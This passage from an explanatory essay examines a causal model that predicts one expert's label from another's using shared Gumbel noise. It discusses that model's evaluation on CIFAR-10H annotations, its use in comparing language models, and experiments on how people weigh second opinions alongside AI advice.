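This argument is weaker for doctors than it may look. The fluctuations for different labels might not be independent. For example, if a patient seems too frail for an operation, radiation and chemotherapy both become more attractive. More importantly, the inference from one doctor to another depends entirely on the two having the same fluctuations, and the theorem gives no reason to think they do, because it is about how one person chooses.

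Unlike in the breast cancer case, joint labels can help here. They can reveal violations of stability, and with enough patients they could also show whether $h'$ agrees with $h$ about radiation 82% of the time or only 70%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez check for violations and use the weights in their graph to compare shared Gumbel noise with separate noise, but they do not compare the Gumbel-Max model with other stable models.

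### Shared noise in language models

Both researchers have since applied the same idea to language models. These models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token and then picking one at random. With Chatzi and other colleagues, they developed counterfactual token generation, which reuses the random numbers behind a text to show how it would have continued if part of it had been different, such as the name of a story's protagonist. Ravfogel and colleagues report that, in this work, Gumbel noise kept the new text closer to the original than dividing a line into intervals did.

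In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) compare language models by having them share noise. Suppose one model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and another 60%. With separate noise, the weaker model wins on 18% of attempts and the stronger on 28%. With shared noise and a stable sampling method, the weaker model never wins and the stronger wins on 10%. The gap between their win rates is 10 points either way, but shared noise removes the wins due to chance.

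Shared noise lets evaluators measure the gap between two models with fewer samples. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared two small Llama models on computer science questions, shared noise achieved the same precision with 40% fewer samples, and with up to 75% fewer for some pairs of very similar models. Shared noise can also change a ranking of three or more models by how often they beat one another. In a test on 500 questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, a Llama model and a compressed version of it tied for first place under separate noise, but the original alone came first under shared noise.

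The 2025 paper accepts Haugh and Singal's point that stability may not always be appropriate. But when evaluators compare language models, they choose how the models pick tokens and can give them all the same random numbers by using the same seed. Nobody can set a doctor's noise, so for human experts, shared noise remains a hypothesis about how they form their opinions.

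## What tests on simulated experts, image labels and human decisions show

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first tested their model on simulated experts who share noise exactly as the model assumes, to see whether the algorithm finds the right groups. They then tested it on labels from real people, who may not share noise in that way.

### Simulated experts

The simulation had 48 experts in five groups of 6 to 13. Every case had 20 random features, and each expert chose among five labels with probabilities that depended on those features. All 48 experts labelled every case, but the algorithm saw only some of the labels, and the researchers varied how many.

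They measured the difficulty of each problem by its edge ratio, which is the share of the pairs the algorithm could still group together that are truly in the same group. When this ratio exceeded 0.3, the algorithm recovered the groups almost perfectly. Its predictions on 1,000 new cases were then about as accurate as those of a model that used the true groups.

An edge ratio of 0.3 takes a fair amount of evidence. The five groups contain 224 of the 1,128 possible pairs, so the ratio would be only about 0.2 if every pair had labelled a case together and no violations had turned up. Reaching 0.3 requires ruling out about 380 of the 904 pairs whose members belong to different groups.

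The researchers also gave the algorithm each expert's true label probabilities, which it would not have in practice, so it never recorded a false violation. The simulation shows that the algorithm works when the model is correct and the probabilities are known, but it provides no evidence that people share noise in this way.

### Labels for everyday images

For human labels, the researchers used CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). It contains 10,000 tiny photographs, each showing one of ten things, such as a cat, a truck or an airplane. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, 2,571 people each labelled 200 images in about 15 minutes for $1.50. Each image received 51 labels on average.

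The annotators agreed unanimously on about 35% of the images. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez removed these to make the data more like medical diagnosis, in which they say experts typically disagree about 20% of the time. They also dropped annotators who had labelled too few of the remaining images or had not used all ten labels. The instructions published with their code describe this step as resampling the data and experts "to obtain a higher disagreement ratio". This left 114 annotators and 1,560 images, 1,257 for training and 303 for testing.

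The researchers used a neural network called VGG19 to turn each image into 512 numbers, which they compressed to 20 features. They then trained a Gaussian naive Bayes model for each annotator. For each label, the model learns the average and spread of every feature among the images the annotator gave that label. It then estimates how probable each label is for a new image, treating the features as independent.

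The grouped Gumbel-Max model combined these estimates with shared noise. The researchers compared it with two baselines:

- The features-only baseline used just the naive Bayes model of the second annotator and ignored the first annotator's label.
- The other baseline multiplied the same estimates by a second set of probabilities, which came from how often the second annotator chose each label when the first annotator had given the observed one.

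For every test image, the researchers took each annotator's label in turn as the first opinion and predicted the other annotators' labels. The table shows how often each method's top prediction was correct.

| Pairs of annotators | Grouped Gumbel-Max model | Features only | Features and first label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 66.8% | 48.9% | 62.0% |
| Same group | 79.9% | 51.3% | 66.0% |
| Different groups | 45.1% | 45.1% | 55.2% |

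In the last row, the grouped model has the same accuracy as the features-only baseline. It ignores the first label when the annotators are in different groups, so the two methods make the same predictions, apart from random variation in the sampling. But the baseline that used the first label was about 10 percentage points more accurate, so the label was useful even across groups. Either annotators in different groups share some noise, or the first label helped make up for poor estimates from the features.

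The three rows imply that about 62% of the test predictions were for annotators in the same group. A system that used the grouped model for those predictions and the second baseline for the rest would therefore have been right about 71% of the time, four percentage points more often than the grouped model alone.

The grouped model beat the second baseline for 101 of the 103 annotators the researchers could compare, so its advantage within groups was not due to a few unusual annotators. The second baseline doesn't use the groups, yet it was also more accurate within groups than across them for 87 of the 103. This suggests that the algorithm found some real similarities among annotators. However, the features-only baseline, which doesn't use the first label, was also more accurate within groups, by 6 points. Part of the difference must therefore come from some annotators or images being easier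 to predict.

### How informative the groups are

The algorithm sorted the 114 annotators into 15 groups, seven of which had only one member. It found 352 violations of conditional stability. Even if each violation involved a different pair of annotators, they would have ruled out only 5.5% of the 6,441 pairs.

That number is surprisingly low. The training images have roughly 100,000 pairs of labels from different annotators, and thousands of those pairs probably disagree. One likely reason is that the researchers looked for violations in the same images they had used to train the naive Bayes models. Suppose one annotator called a training image a cat and another called it a dog. Training tends to make "cat" more probable in the first annotator's model and "dog" more probable in the second's, so the disagreement looks like one that conditional stability permits. A stricter test would check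 for violations on images held back from training.

The naive Bayes models were also weak. Each had to estimate 400 averages and spreads from about 145 labelled images, and they predicted fewer than half of the labels correctly on pictures that people usually recognise. Everything in a picture that the 20 features leave out counts as noise in the causal model, so much of the "shared noise" here may come from both annotators recognising the same object, such as a cat. This use of the model is legitimate, but a hospital with detailed records might gain much less from the first opinion.

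Paid annotators are also an imperfect substitute for specialists. They worked separately, as the model requires, but they disagree for different reasons than doctors do. An annotator may differ from others because she misread a blurry picture, while a surgeon may differ from other doctors because her training makes her favour operations. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) report in *Capturing human categorization of natural images* that annotators most often confused cats with dogs, horses with deer, and cars with trucks.

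### A baseline that repeats the first label

A simpler method is to predict that the second annotator will agree with the first. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez do not report how well this works, but published figures for the whole dataset allow an estimate.

According to Battleday and colleagues, annotators were right about 95% of the time, and about 34% of the images had unanimous labels. If everyone was right about the unanimous images, then accuracy on the other 66% was

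$$\frac{0.95 - 0.34}{0.66} \approx 0.924.$$

If two randomly chosen annotators make their mistakes independently on each image, they are both right at least $0.924^2$, or about 85%, of the time. They would agree somewhat more often than that, because mistakes cluster on difficult images and two annotators sometimes make the same mistake. Predicting that the second annotator will repeat the first one's label would therefore be right at least 85% of the time on the images without full agreement, compared with 66.8% for the grouped model on its test set.

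This estimate covers the whole of CIFAR-10H, whereas the researchers deliberately chose data with more disagreement. A harder version of the dataset, from *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022), gives a more pessimistic figure. Goh and colleagues considered the agreement in the full dataset "unrealistically high", so they started with the 25 least accurate annotators and kept adding the next worst until every image had a label. These 511 annotators were still right 90.9% of the time on average. The same arithmetic gives an accuracy of 86% on images without full agreement and a score of about 74% for repeating the first label, which is still better than the grouped model's overall result but worse than its 79.9% within groups.

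Copying the first answer would score as low as 66.8% only if the annotators disagreed about a third of the time. This is possible if the selection strongly favoured difficult images, and anyone with the published data could check. Until someone does, the experiment shows that the grouped model improves on its own naive Bayes components, but not that it is better than copying the first answer.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for the researchers' proposed uses. A program that always repeats the first label might be right 85% of the time, but it would never predict a disagreement, so it could not help a hospital decide when to ask for another opinion. The hospital needs to know whether disagreement is more common in cases where the model gives it a higher probability. The grouped model might do well on this test even if it were less accurate than repeating the first label. The paper reports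 how often the most likely label was correct and which labels the models confused, but not how well the predicted probabilities identify disagreements.

### Models that pool data across annotators

Both baselines learn about each annotator separately, which makes them easy to beat when each annotator has labelled few images. The table does not include a pooled model, which would learn what the images show from everyone's labels and then adjust for the individual. Researchers who study language have moved toward such models, which learn a short list of numbers describing each annotator alongside a shared model of the texts.

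Goh and colleagues provide some evidence of what pooling can achieve on these images. They trained image classifiers on the majority label for each image in their harder dataset. The better classifier correctly labeled 94.0% of images not seen in training, compared with 90.9% for the average annotator. Even if all its errors fell on images without full agreement, it would correctly label 91% of those. Annotators in the full dataset correctly label roughly 92% of such images, so the classifier's answer would match a random annotator's label on at least 83% of them, without using a first opinion.

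This too is an estimate, and the comparison favors the classifier, which learned from about 8,000 images, while the naive Bayes models learned from at most 1,257. But it suggests that the weak image models caused much of the difficulty in the original experiment. The grouped Gumbel-Max model can use any method of estimating an expert's probabilities, so better image models could improve it as well, though knowing the first opinion would then improve the predictions less.

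CROWDLAB aims to find the correct label, not to predict a particular person's answer. It takes a weighted average of a classifier's probabilities and the annotators' answers, giving more weight to annotators who tend to agree with others. When Goh and colleagues gave every annotator the same weight, performance fell surprisingly little. If differences between these annotators matter so little, CIFAR-10H may be a poor dataset for testing a model designed to capture them.

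Even with more recent classifiers, people's disagreements still need to be studied directly. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight image models and tested them on CIFAR-10H and on a dataset of facial expressions. Two of the models labelled 93% and 95% of the CIFAR-10H images correctly. But the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was only 0.24 to 0.55 across the two datasets, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the images in the same order. On half of the CIFAR-10H images, all eight models gave the same answer while the annotators were divided.

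That last figure overstates the problem, since with about 50 annotators per image, a single careless click counts as disagreement. The weak correlations are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that a hospital should not use an ordinary classifier's confidence to decide which patients need a second doctor. Training on people's disagreements works better. When Peterson and colleagues trained classifiers on all the human labels for each image instead of one correct label, the classifiers became about 5% better at predicting the annotators' second most common choice.

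### Deciding when and whom to ask

A system can predict whether experts will disagree without inferring any individual expert's opinion. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez cite a 2019 example, *Direct uncertainty prediction for medical second opinions*, by Maithra Raghu and colleagues. This simpler approach may be enough if a hospital only wants to know which patients to send to a second doctor.

In the invented example of the dazed patients, the first opinion helps predict disagreement. The two doctors disagree on 13% of patients with that record, so a system that uses only the record would give all of them a 13% chance of disagreement. Once A has given a grade, the chance is 20% if the grade was "severe" and 10% if it was "mild". The hospital could use this difference to decide which patients to send to B first.

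Choosing whom to ask requires a prediction about a particular person. De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski propose recommending experts who are likely to disagree with an algorithm. That problem is easier in one respect, because the algorithm's output is based on the record and, unlike a doctor's opinion, contains no clue to anything the record omits.

### What people do with second opinions

Even an accurate prediction is useful only if it leads to better decisions. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three randomised experiments on how people use second opinions when they already have advice from an AI model. Participants saw real opinions from other people, not opinions inferred by a causal model. They judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, and the AI model's recommendation was right for 15.

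The second opinions came from 34 people who had judged the reviews earlier. Lu and colleagues selected three sets of these people, who agreed with the AI model on about 77%, 50% and 30% of the reviews, respectively.

The first experiment had 428 participants. A control group saw only the AI model's recommendations, while the other participants also saw a peer's opinion on every review. Those who saw peers' opinions followed wrong recommendations less often, but they also rejected correct ones more often. With the peers who agreed most with the AI model, the rate of following wrong recommendations fell by about 12 percentage points, and the rate of rejecting correct ones rose by about 6. Because the AI model was right three times as often as it was wrong, the smaller change affected more reviews, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

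The quality of the opinions helps explain this. There were only two possible answers, so a peer who disagreed with a wrong recommendation must have been right. The published agreement rates imply that the three sets of peers were right on roughly 72%, 52% and 42% of the reviews, compared with 75% for the AI model. A second opinion from a competent specialist might help more.

The second experiment, with 516 participants, tested whether the stated source of a second opinion matters. Lu and colleagues told some participants that the opinions came from another person and others that they came from another AI model, although people had written all of them. The stated source made no significant difference. The opinions again reduced reliance on the AI model whether it was right or wrong, and two of the four groups that saw them were significantly less accurate than the control group.

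The third experiment had 336 participants, and those outside the control group could choose when to see a second opinion. Only about a third ever asked for one. The 31 people who asked at least once and received opinions from the peers who agreed most with the AI model followed 47% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 61% for similar people in the control group. They did not reject significantly more correct recommendations. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but in such a small group that difference could easily be due to chance. People who requested opinions from the peers who agreed least with the AI model did reject more correct recommendations.

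These results support giving second opinions selectively, and they show that people are not very good at choosing when to ask for one. Participants who asked for opinions from the most agreeable peers did so on 51% of the reviews that the AI model got wrong and 47% of those it got right. A system that predicts disagreement might choose better. But one that always picks the colleague most likely to disagree could do harm, because participants trusted correct advice less when they saw a peer contradict it.

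The experiments did not test how doctors would respond to an opinion that a colleague never gave. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call for user studies in which specialists see the model's inferred opinions. Such a study would need to check whether doctors treat "your colleague would probably say severe" as a forecast or give it as much weight as a second examination.
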